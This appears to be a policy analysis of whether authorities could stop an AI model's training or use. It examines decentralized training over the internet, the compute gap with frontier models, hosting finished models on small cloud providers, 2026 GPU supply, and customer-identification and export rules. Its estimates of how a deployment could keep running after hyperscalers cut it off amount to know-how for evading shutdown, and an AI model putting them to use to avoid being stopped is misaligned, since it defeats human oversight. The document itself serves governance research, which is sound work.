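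Shared control could plausibly reduce some risks. A company that owns a model and all its computers can change the model's purpose, restrict who uses it or misuse it without asking anyone. If many parties have to cooperate to run the model, each has less power to do these things alone. Decentralised.co makes a related argument for decentralized computing in general, warning that cloud companies could block legitimate work in fields such as medical imaging and scientific research.

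Decentralization is a disadvantage when a model is already causing harm and has to be stopped within hours. Even if all participants would agree to stop it, they still need to learn of the problem, decide and act. Some might disagree or earn money by continuing. Whether decentralization reduces risk overall therefore depends partly on whether misuse by a powerful owner is a greater danger than a system that nobody can stop quickly.

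Long's argument also depends on how many computers hold each piece of the model. If each piece is on only one computer, any owner can interrupt the model by disconnecting, which makes it easy to stop but unreliable to use. A practical network would keep several copies of each piece so that it could keep running when some computers leave. To stop the model, an authority would then have to remove every copy of at least one piece and prevent the remaining participants from restoring it.

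## Training large models on scattered machines

The no-off problem concerns a model that already runs on many people's computers. Some groups also want to train models by pooling machines over the internet. If they could train a leading model this way, authorities would lose one of their better chances to shut one down, because the largest training runs now take place at a few big sites.

### Why training needs fast links

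A model learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The simplest way to share that work among machines is data parallelism. Every machine holds a complete copy of the model, reads a different part of the training data and calculates how each parameter should change. The machines then average these proposed changes, called gradients, and apply the result so that all the copies match again. A long run repeats this training step hundreds of thousands of times. Each parameter has its own gradient, so machines training a larger model must exchange more data at every step.

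Data centers have special networks for this. Long (2024), in *Decentralized Training Looms*, puts their links at about 500 gigabits per second, compared with 200 megabits between machines on the internet. Home connections typically upload at only about 60 megabits, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). The article calculates how long it would take to train a model like China's DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, over connections that slow:

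- The model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, in batches of up to 63 million. That makes about 235,000 steps.
- At 32 bits per parameter, sending the gradients and receiving the average moves about 43 trillion bits per step, which takes about eight days.
- At eight days each, 235,000 exchanges take about 5,000 years.

If each exchange had to finish within ten minutes, the largest possible model would have about 600 million parameters.

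### Fewer and smaller exchanges

DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, makes the exchanges less frequent. Each machine starts from the same copy of the model, trains alone for many steps, and then sends only the difference between its parameters and those of the starting copy. The machines average these differences, update the shared copy and start again. Douillard and colleagues found that machines could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cuts traffic by a factor of 500. In the DeepSeek example, this would reduce the 5,000 years to ten.

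Two other methods make each exchange smaller. Quantization sends each number with less precision, so going from 32 bits to 4 cuts the traffic by a factor of eight. Sparsification sends only some of the changes, usually the largest. Machines often store the rest and add them to the next exchange, so small changes are eventually sent too. Sending a quarter of the changes at 4 bits each would reduce the ten years to about four months. That figure covers only communication. Epoch AI cautioned that researchers had yet to test many of these methods at scale or in combination.

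Training this way also wastes some computing power. With DiLoCo, going from one node (a participating site or computer) to eight hurts performance about as much as dividing the computing power by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase divides the effective computing power by another 1.5, then using 10,000 nodes, a little over four such increases, would divide it by about 6. This is a crude extrapolation, because 10,000 nodes is more than a thousand times the eight it starts from.

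Data parallelism also requires every node to hold the whole model, so most home computers can't be used for large models. Pluralis, the company that published Long's article, instead splits the model across machines, and each machine processes a few layers and passes its results to the next. This method works better for larger models, because doubling a model's width doubles the traffic but quadruples the computation. Pluralis has also compressed the traffic up to 100-fold. It has trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way, and one with 7.5 billion on volunteers' machines.

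### Results so far

The table compares three models trained over the internet with two trained in ordinary clusters. The scores come from *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). The operation counts use a common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, whose result for INTELLECT-1 matches Epoch AI's figure.

| Model | Trained | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | MMLU score |
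|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
| Consilience | Over the internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
| LLM360 K2 | In a cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | In a cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% |

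MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four answers per question, so guessing scores about 25 percent. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 scored only slightly higher than that, and the version of Nous Research's Consilience that Lidin and colleagues tested scored no better than guessing. Covenant-72B was the first of the three to match a cluster-trained model of similar size.

Covenant-72B was also open to anyone with suitable hardware, while the other two internet runs accepted only approved participants. Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips and trained for 30 steps, or about 20 minutes, between exchanges. It then sent 64 of every 4,096 changes to the model's weights, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position, which is about 146 times less data than sending every change at 32 bits. Lidin and colleagues report that exchanges took 70 seconds on average, so the chips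 were busy 94.5 percent of the time. But a compressed update is about 2 gigabytes, which would take over two minutes to upload at their stated limit of 110 megabits per second. Either the connections were faster or some of the transfer overlapped with training.

The comparison with Llama 2 may make Covenant-72B look better than it is. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) gives an MMLU score of 61.1 for the model after about 1 trillion tokens. Much of the later rise to 67.1 may come from a final training stage that used better data, more than a quarter of which was examples of following instructions. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that differences in data and training recipes make the comparison imperfect. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so Covenant-72B was still far behind the leading models of 2026 when it matched Llama 2.

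A modest cluster can still do much more computation than the scattered machines that trained Covenant-72B. At most 20 participants contributed to each round of that run. If each brought the minimum, they had about 160 B200s, or roughly 400 H100-equivalents. In August 2026, the open research project Marin began training a model with 535 billion parameters, about 23 billion of which are active for each token. 虎嗅网's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) puts the run at 2.7 × 10^24 operations, almost six times as many as Covenant-72B, on 11 Nvidia systems with 792 chips in total. The Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation donated the computing power. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gives December 1 as the expected end of the main phase.

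Research into training on smaller machines is at an earlier stage. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) divided a model into blocks that learn separately, so a machine needs memory for only one block. On a small text benchmark, their model's prediction error was 1.36, versus about 1.32 for a model trained in the usual way. They ran the main experiments on one GPU or a single eight-GPU server, and their largest tests across the internet used three computers.

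### Why catching up is unlikely this decade

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computing power than leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. But the computing power used in internet runs had been growing 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models, so the gap was shrinking by a factor of four each year. At that rate, it would close in about five years. Epoch AI gives five and a half years, which would mean mid-2031.

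Epoch AI's doubts are mainly about things other than slow connections. It estimates that stronger compression would have let INTELLECT-1's participants train a model eight times larger. A model that size would usually also get eight times as much data, so training it would take 64 times as many operations. Exchanging data while the chips keep working could multiply that by another four. Together, these changes would raise INTELLECT-1's total from 6 × 10^22 operations to about 1.5 × 10^25.

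The greater difficulty is finding enough chips, and Epoch AI uses two older projects to estimate how many a network might attract. One was Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak speed, it would perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation. Kryś and colleagues warn against applying Folding@home's raw speed directly to AI, which is a very different kind of work.

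Bitcoin, the other project, pays its participants. Epoch AI values Bitcoin's mining equipment at about $30 billion, roughly the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data center, which could train a model using 3 × 10^27 operations. Long bases a bolder comparison on electricity use, which averaged 17 gigawatts among Bitcoin miners in 2022. Cost is the better measure because AI chips cost far more per watt than mining machines.

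Mining machines cannot train AI models, so the Bitcoin comparison is only a guide to how much money a network might attract. Miners earn coins that already have a market price, but a group training a free model must find another way to pay for chips. Akash needed subsidies to keep much of its hardware, and Pearl's rewards attracted many GPUs that did no useful AI work. Even $30 billion is only slightly more than Nebius alone expected to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026.

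From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that internet training runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger, and that their rapid growth could last three to six years. But at Epoch AI's own figure of 20-fold growth a year, the runs would become 50 times larger in 1.3 years and 5,000 times larger in 2.8 years, so the growth would end well before the five years needed to catch up.

Growth may already have slowed. Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues reported in March 2026, used about eight times as many training operations as INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect reported in December 2024. That increase over 15 months is roughly fivefold a year. At that rate the gap would not shrink, though two runs are too few to establish a trend.

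Epoch AI may also have overestimated the size of Covenant AI's network. It put the network at 9 × 10^17 operations per second, about 1/300 of a leading data center's rate. Lidin and colleagues' figures imply that the training run processed about 200 million tokens every 21 minutes and took about 80 days. That works out to 7 × 10^16 operations per second, less than 1/4,000 of the data center's rate.

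### Leading models trained with less computing power

Anthropic's training figures suggest a smaller gap. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, discusses how AI companies could measure progress in order to slow it down. Kaplan said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model improves by attempting tasks and getting scores, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

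Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, so using 10^26 as the target cuts the gap to a fifth. The times below start from Covenant-72B and assume that internet runs grow 20-fold a year:

| Target | Gap | Time to close if the target grows fivefold a year | Time to close if the target stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | About 1,050 times | 5.0 years | 2.3 years |
| 10^26 (upper limit for most 2026 Claude models) | About 210 times | 3.9 years | 1.8 years |

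The computing power needed to train a frontier model could stay the same, or even fall. Kaplan thinks a developer might remain at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Projections from March 2026 suggest that a training run over the internet could reach that size by early 2028 if growth returned to 20-fold a year, or by mid-2029 at the recent fivefold rate. If 10^26 operations is enough, Epoch AI's conclusion that internet runs will not catch up this decade looks less secure than it did in 2025.

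But "most" Claude models may not include the strongest ones. In the LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov suggests that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models may have used more computation, and considers 3 × 10^26 operations a possible figure for the first version of Fable 5. The gap would then be about 630-fold.

Equal computing power also wouldn't produce an equally capable model. Anthropic attributes much of its recent progress to better algorithms, many of which it presumably keeps secret. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). An internet project would need similar methods, extra computing power to make up for infrequent exchanges, and many chips for experiments before the main run. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource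 in AI research, partly because experiments use so much of it.

Anthropic's figures may matter more for how many ordinary providers could host a leading training run. A run of 10^26 operations needs tens of thousands of H100s. CoreWeave has far more than that, and several smaller neoclouds may own enough, though few would have that many to spare. An authority would have more companies to watch, but a customer that large would still be easy to notice.

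### Who could stop a scattered training run

Kryś and colleagues distinguish two arrangements that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organization trains a model across several distant sites. In decentralized training, many independent parties contribute machines, and no central organization coordinates them. Both use methods such as DiLoCo, but they pose very different problems for shutting down an AI system.

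Large companies already train models across several data centers, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 and Google did with Gemini 1.5. They usually do this to get enough electricity, since it is easier to find a few hundred megawatts in many places than several gigawatts in one. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometers of dedicated fiber. Each link would be about 100 million times as fast as a home connection, yet the network would add less than 1 percent to the cost of building the data centers.

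Spreading a training run over 23 sites does little to protect it from being shut down, because the company coordinating it can stop the work at every site. If that company refused, an authority might have to deal with several building owners and local governments, but it could find the sites easily. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, told Transformer for its article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that only around a dozen companies own data centers that can supply enough computing power for leading models. Anthropic's figures suggest that the number may now be higher.

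Decentralized training could do more to weaken what Kryś and colleagues call "shutdownability", the ability to stop a model's training or use when it behaves dangerously or people misuse it. They note that most existing networks still have a central server that combines the updates or a central organization that assigns and monitors the work. A peer-to-peer network could work without either. If a machine failed, the others would reorganize and bring in a replacement.

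Anyone could join the Covenant-72B training run, but it relied on several central elements. Participants exchanged updates through storage run by Cloudflare. A validator program tested the updates and chose which to use, and Covenant AI's team changed the training settings during the run. Cloudflare, the validator's operator and Covenant AI could probably each have interrupted the training, at least for a time. The participants' servers were expensive data-center machines, so cloud companies may have hosted many of them. None of these parties could have recalled the copies of the model that participants already held.

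Cutting off individual participants would have had less effect. An average of 24 were submitting updates at any time, but each round used only about 17, so others could quickly replace those who left. At least 70 took part over the whole run. In Toth and Oprisa's simulations, training tolerated some missing updates, but quality dropped sharply when fewer than about 60 percent arrived in time.

A decentralized run is less fragile than one in an ordinary cluster, but it still needs many machines. In the earlier example of 4,000 chips at fifty providers, about 200 stayed on after termination. Even if training could continue on those 200, it would take about twenty times as long, so three months of work would become five years. Shutting down most of the machines would be enough to delay the model greatly.

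Kryś and colleagues expect hyperscalers to keep developing the most advanced models despite advances in decentralized training. These companies can adopt any improvement that decentralized projects discover, and they can afford more chips and faster memory. If hyperscalers do stay ahead, the models that an authority would most want to stop during training will mostly be in large data centers, where termination is easiest.

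Reinforcement learning may be an exception because it needs fewer exchanges between machines than earlier training does. Many computers can separately generate attempts at a task, even with a slightly outdated copy of the model, while a smaller group uses the results to update the model. Reinforcement learning can also improve a model a great deal. According to 机器之心, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text before this stage, but they scored 130 and 140.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities.

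Prime Intellect used this method for INTELLECT-2, starting from an existing open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. More than 800 nodes contributed, and the machines generating attempts used four times as much computing power as those updating the model. Later tests cited by Kryś and colleagues suggested that INTELLECT-2 performed worse than its starting model, though decentralized training may not have been the cause. A group that improved on this result could produce a stronger model without training one from scratch, and most of the computing power would go to inference.

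## Running finished models on smaller providers

Smaller providers can run finished models much more easily than they can train them, because each copy works independently and even a very large model can fit on a single server. A cloud company with 400 chips could not train a leading model in a reasonable time, but it could run up to fifty copies of one if it had the model's parameters.

### How much memory one copy needs

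A model runs at a practical speed only if its parameters fit in the chips' memory. The parameters' size in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by 8. The chips also need working memory for each conversation in progress.

A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, or 80 GB per chip. One with eight H200s has 1,128 GB.

| Parameters | Bits per parameter | Space for parameters | Eight H100s (640 GB) | Eight H200s (1,128 GB) |
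|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 billion | 4 | 60 GB | Fits on one chip | Fits on one chip |
| 671 billion | 8 | 671 GB | Too large | Fits |
| 1 trillion | 4 | 500 GB | Fits | Fits |
| 1 trillion | 8 | 1,000 GB | Too large | Fits, with little room to spare |
| 1 trillion | 16 | 2,000 GB | Too large | Too large |

Storing each parameter in fewer bits means rounding it, which can make the model less accurate. Developers can limit the damage by training the model with the rounding applied.

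At 4 bits, the trillion-parameter model leaves 140 GB of an H100 server's memory for working memory. A model designed like DeepSeek-V3 needs about 70 kilobytes per token of conversation, or 7 GB for 100,000 tokens. The server can therefore hold at most twenty conversations of that length at once, or about a thousand chats of 2,000 tokens.

Real models can take more space than the rule suggests. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was among the leading open-weight models of early 2026 and has about a trillion parameters. Moonshot stores most of them at 4 bits and the rest at higher precision, so the files total nearly 600 GB. That leaves very little working memory on eight H100s, but plenty on eight H200s.

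Eight chips per copy is well below the few dozen that Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024. In the earlier example of fifty providers with eighty chips each, one provider that failed to act could therefore keep up to ten copies running. On Akash, about a dozen GPUs might stay on after a shutdown, which could be enough for one copy if eight of them were data-center chips in the same server.

The smallest server that can hold a model is usually not the cheapest way to run it. Kimi K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small part of its parameters for each token. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, large mixture-of-experts models run best on the newest systems, such as Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, which links 72 chips. A small provider with older servers can run Kimi K2.5, but probably at a higher cost per token.

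### How many users one server can carry

*The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, by Ornn, a company that tracks GPU rents, gives the cost of running gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model that uses 5.1 billion parameters for each token. On a rented B200, a million output tokens cost $0.15 if the chip is always busy and $0.47 under more realistic conditions. One can estimate a server's output from these costs.

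B200s rented for a little over $6 an hour at the time, judging by the price changes reported in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026). Dividing the rent by the cost per token gives about 11,000 tokens per second for a chip that is always busy. In the realistic case it gives 3,600, so a server with eight B200s would produce about 29,000.

Kimi K2.5 uses about 32 billion parameters per token, six times as many. If output falls in proportion, the same server would produce about 4,600 tokens per second. This is a rough estimate, because the true figure depends on the software and conversation length.

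The number of users depends on what they do:

- If a chat user receives 10,000 tokens a day, a server running at that rate around the clock could serve 40,000 people. Demand drops at night, so 20,000 is more realistic.
- If an AI agent produces 50 tokens per second without a break, the server could run about 90 agents.

OpenAI's figures suggest something similar for chat. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between inference and research in 2025, and that it had around one billion users. Half of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents is about 870,000, or one for every 1,150 users. At that ratio, eight B200s, each equal to about 2.5 H100s, would serve about 23,000 users.

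The close match is partly luck, since 10,000 tokens a day is a guess. The OpenAI figure also leaves out chips that Microsoft uses to offer OpenAI's models to its own customers, which Epoch AI thinks might add about 25 percent to it.

Older chips are still useful for running finished models. Ornn found that running gpt-oss-120b cost $0.12 per million tokens on the A100, which Nvidia announced in 2020, and $0.27 on the H100, when both chips were in constant use. The two results came from different test setups, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Ornn also argues that long-running agents and large batches of work tolerate delay and can use whatever hardware is cheapest. An AI system made up of long-running agents could therefore run on the older chips that many small providers have.

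### Why splitting a copy across the internet slows it

A model generates one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Each token also requires running all the model's layers in order. Chips in the same server exchange results within microseconds, whereas a message between two homes typically takes tens of milliseconds.

If somebody spreads the 500 GB model over gaming PCs whose graphics cards have 24 GB each, the parameters alone fill 21 cards. If each PC takes 30 milliseconds to pass its results to the next, the trip around all 21 takes 0.63 seconds per token, not counting the calculations. A 500-token answer then takes more than five minutes, compared with ten seconds on a server that produces 50 tokens per second for each user.

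Faster connections would help much less than they do in training, where the machines exchange far more data. Here each PC passes on only about 14 kilobytes per token, which a home connection can upload in about two milliseconds. The rest of the delay comes mostly from distance and the equipment along the route.

A chain of PCs can still work on many conversations at once, so its total output may be acceptable even though each user waits a long time. But the model is interrupted if any one PC goes offline. If each PC has a 1 percent chance of going offline in a given hour, there is a 19 percent chance that at least one of the 21 will. Keeping backup copies of each piece reduces that risk but requires more PCs.

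Delay can be a problem between professional data centers too. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had problems with latency and mismatched chips when it connected Colossus 1 to its other sites. SpaceX then rented the data center to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, so a site that was hard to use as part of a larger system was evidently still very valuable on its own.

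For large models, then, an authority would mainly be concerned with the owners of complete data-center servers. Gaming PCs matter more for small models, because a model with 20 billion parameters takes 10 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter and fits on one good gaming card.

### Which models another provider could run

A provider needs a copy of a model to run it, and Ornn notes that closed models are available only through deployments that their developers authorize. If every provider with a copy of a closed model stops running it, other companies cannot run it on their idle chips.

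However, several companies may already hold copies of a closed model. Any of Anthropic's six or more suppliers that handles inference needs a copy. If an authority stops the model only at Amazon and Google, copies at the other suppliers can keep running.

Open-weight models are available at many more companies. Ornn cites September 2026 figures showing that OpenRouter, which connects customers to companies hosting AI models, listed 18 to 22 providers for several popular open-weight models. A customer who lost one provider would still have at least 17 others already running the same model.

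Those providers are not perfect substitutes. The most expensive charged between 1.8 and 5.6 times as much as the cheapest, and Ornn points out that they differ in precision, capacity and reliability. The best closed models also scored higher than any open-weight model in Ornn's comparison, so an authority worried about the most capable systems would often be dealing with a closed model. In that case, the number of companies with a copy matters more than the number with spare chips.

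### A mass service and a small deployment

About 4.2 million H100-equivalents were outside the hyperscalers, China and xAI at the end of 2025. Nobody publishes how much of that capacity was available. The table shows how many H100-equivalents there would be if different shares were available, compared with the roughly 870,000 that OpenAI used for inference. It counts each chip as one H100-equivalent.

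| Assumed share that is free | H100-equivalents | Part of OpenAI's inference it could carry | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4,200 | 0.5% | 525 |
| 0.5% | 21,000 | 2% | 2,600 |
| 2% | 84,000 | 10% | 10,500 |
| 5% | 210,000 | 24% | 26,000 |
| 10% | 420,000 | 48% | 52,500 |

If 2 percent were available, a service of OpenAI's size that lost its usual providers could move about a tenth of its work to smaller ones. It would also keep any machines it already rented from companies such as CoreWeave, unless those companies also cut it off.

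Even a tenth is probably too high, because only 2.5 million to 3.4 million of the 4.2 million were probably running. Two percent of those would carry 6 to 8 percent of OpenAI's inference. OpenAI also seems to be growing faster than the market, so the same free share would cover less of its service each year. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's computing power to grow about fourfold in 2026, while the world's total grew threefold.

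The company could keep more of its users by offering a smaller model. Judging by the number of parameters each uses per token, gpt-oss-120b needs about a sixth as much arithmetic as Kimi K2.5. A service that made a similar switch could produce more than half of its former output with a tenth of its former capacity, but it would no longer be running the model that an authority wanted to stop.

Moving a mass service would also take time, because ten thousand servers would probably come from dozens or hundreds of companies. That many orders from one customer would be hard to miss, even for providers that do not normally share information.

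A small deployment of ten servers could serve a few hundred thousand chat users or run about 900 agents, based on the estimates for Kimi K2.5 on B200s. It would take up less than a thousandth of the 10,500 servers available if 2 percent of capacity were free. If only 0.1 percent were free, there would still be room for more than fifty such deployments.

So losing access to the hyperscalers would sharply shrink a mass-market service. But a deployment of ten servers might continue almost unchanged unless nearly every provider with a few free servers refused to host it.

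### How much capacity was free in 2026

For most of 2026, new customers could get very little AI computing power. Any spare capacity was most likely to appear on the short-term market. According to SemiAnalysis, providers there seldom change their prices, so the share of machines already rented is a better sign of demand than the advertised price.

By March 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that short-term capacity had sold out for every type of GPU and that customers were refusing to give up the machines they had. When it looked for 64 H100s or H200s (eight servers), half the providers it asked had none left. Customers had already booked all the new capacity due to come online until August or September. Some renters were subletting parts of their clusters.

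The price of one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 per chip per hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. In May, Epoch AI estimated that GPU rental prices had risen about 30 percent since the start of the year, and thought the growth of OpenAI and Anthropic was the most likely cause.

Ornn offers a more direct measure for one older chip, the A100. On March 1, customers were renting 74 percent of the A100s that providers listed for short-term use, and by September 1 they were renting 90 percent. The number listed grew by 13 percent in that time, so the number sitting idle fell by more than half. These figures cover only the short-term market and the providers that Ornn tracks.

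In September, a tenth of the listed A100s were still free, so Nanos and colleagues exaggerated when they wrote that "GPU supply has gone to zero". But the short-term market is a small part of all capacity outside the largest owners, so the free share of that capacity was probably well below 2 percent. If it was 0.5 percent, smaller providers could have carried only about 2 percent of OpenAI's inference. Even a small deployment might have had trouble finding several servers of the same type in one place.

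Termination could itself free some capacity at smaller providers. If the hyperscalers cut off a mass service, they would have hundreds of thousands of chips to rent to other customers, and some of those customers would move from smaller providers. The move would probably take months, because most of these customers have contracts lasting a year or more.

### What changed in the autumn

Prices fell noticeably in November, though from a very high level. SpaceX资讯, relaying a report by the Chinese news service Cailianshe, gives Ornn's figures for actual rentals in late November:

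| Chip | Recent peak | Fall since then | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | Mid-October | 24% | $10.87 |
| H200 | November 11 | 16% | $6.53 |
| B200 | November 8 | 9% | $9.07 |

Even after its price fell, the B200 cost 48 percent more to rent than in late August. In the week to November 28, the B200's price rose 4.7 percent to $9.52, while the B300's fell 5.7 percent, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

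A price cut by SpaceX was the clearest sign that supply was loosening. According to a SemiAnalysis client note described in 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026), SpaceX cut its rents for small clusters of Blackwell chips by up to 35 percent, from $15–$15.50 an hour to $10–$12. The new price was about what Anthropic and Google paid for much larger orders, so the extra charge for small customers had almost disappeared.

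According to the same note, Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX was offering them for early 2027 at around $5 an hour, 23 percent below the market price. They would fill 6,250 eight-chip servers, each with enough memory for Kimi K2.5. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so these chips equal about 60 percent of the 84,000 H100-equivalents in the 2 percent case.

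Large blocks like this can become available fairly quickly. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that either side can end SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic, Google and others on 90 days' notice. But SpaceX controls the whole block, so an authority that wanted to keep a particular customer off those 50,000 chips would have to persuade only one company.

Smaller surpluses are harder to track. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported, citing brokers, that some AI startups seemed to have committed to more servers than they needed. As with other resellers, the cloud company that runs the servers may not know who the new user is.

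Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said that prices were falling for deployments of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer but rising for some tightly connected clusters, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). He was defending his own company's prices, but the pattern is plausible because large training runs need tightly connected clusters and inference often does not. If he is right, hardware suited to small deployments became easier to rent.

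Analysts disagreed about whether the surplus would last. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". New US rules were also blocking Chinese companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centers, which could free those chips for other customers. JPMorgan had estimated in June that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027.

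Demand was less certain. US businesses tracked by the payments company Ramp increased their spending on AI tokens by 42 percent in July but by only 1.5 percent over the next two months combined. Growth picked up again in November. SemiAnalysis did not think the market had peaked, and CoreWeave's chief executive said demand was still growing faster than the industry could build.

By the end of November, capacity was probably easier to find than in the spring, but there was no sign of a general glut. Having 2 percent of capacity free looked more plausible for early 2027 than it had for most of 2026. The smaller neoclouds were under the most pressure because they have few long contracts with large customers and depend on short-term rentals and older chips. If spare capacity grows, they will have the most idle servers and the strongest reasons to accept new customers quickly.

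## Rules that could reach small providers

A neocloud with idle servers has little commercial reason to question a new customer closely. The law could give it one, but most existing rules and proposals focus on large customers, foreign customers or the companies that develop AI models. These are the main US and EU measures:

| Measure | Whom it binds | Status | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| US customer-identification rule | US cloud companies and foreign resellers of their services | Proposed in January 2024; unfinished a year later, when President Trump revoked the order behind its AI provisions | American customers; foreign clouds |
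| US remote-access rule | Exporters and foreign holders of advanced chips | In force since November 19, 2026 | Small customers; customers without a parent company in China or another listed country |
| Remote Access Security Act | Nobody directly; gives the Commerce Department new powers | Passed the House in January 2026; awaiting the Senate in November | Depends on the rules Commerce writes |
| Cloud Security Act | Cloud companies that choose to report misuse | Introduced in June 2026 | Companies that choose not to |
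| EU AI Act | Developers of AI models | In force | Companies that only host models |
| EU NIS2 directive | Medium-sized and large cloud and data-center companies | In force | Most very small companies |
| White House accord | Companies that volunteer | Signed in September 2026 | Specialized neoclouds, judging by the six companies named in December |

### Checking who the customer is

Banks must establish who their customers are, a duty often called know-your-customer (KYC). In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out large amounts of computing power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes such schemes as requiring a provider to check the customer's identity, owners, key staff and stated purpose. The provider would also add up the customer's chip-hours and trigger a warning when the total reached fixed fractions of a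 legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data.

An investigator would have to identify the account causing harm by other means, but these records would then show who is behind it, whom to call and whether the same company has other accounts.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, make sure that their foreign resellers did the same, and report foreign customers who trained large AI models. Commerce could also have ordered the companies to restrict or close certain foreign accounts.

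*Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional in 2024, predicted that the rule would almost certainly become policy. The Commerce Department had not finished it by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on which the rule's AI provisions were based. The identity checks were also based on a 2021 order about foreign hackers, so the department could in principle still adopt them. In April 2026, Ansari rated customer identification as "near-term", meaning it needs more engineering but no new research.

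Even a finished rule would not have covered an American company renting from an American neocloud, or any customer of a foreign cloud that doesn't resell American services. A marketplace such as Vast.ai could probably have complied, since it manages its renters' accounts. On Akash, about 60 separate providers would each have had to comply, and they may know a renter only by a blockchain address.

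### Export controls on rented chips

For years, US law stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced American chips but let them rent the same chips in other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

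BIS changed its policy in November 2026. A company now needs a license to export advanced chips, or to transfer them abroad, if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance.

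That measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. The 2023 executive order required reports on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or about 50,000 H100s at 8 bits. The new rule applies to much smaller providers, but only if they serve customers from the listed countries.

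The rule comes close to a know-your-customer (KYC) duty for many neoclouds outside the United States. The text quoted in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) requires data-center operators to investigate "any direct or indirect ownership or control" of their customers by people in the listed countries. Operators already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or face export restrictions. In June, by contrast, Crowell & Moring had written in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) that legitimate data-center operators did not have to stop existing uses for the time being.

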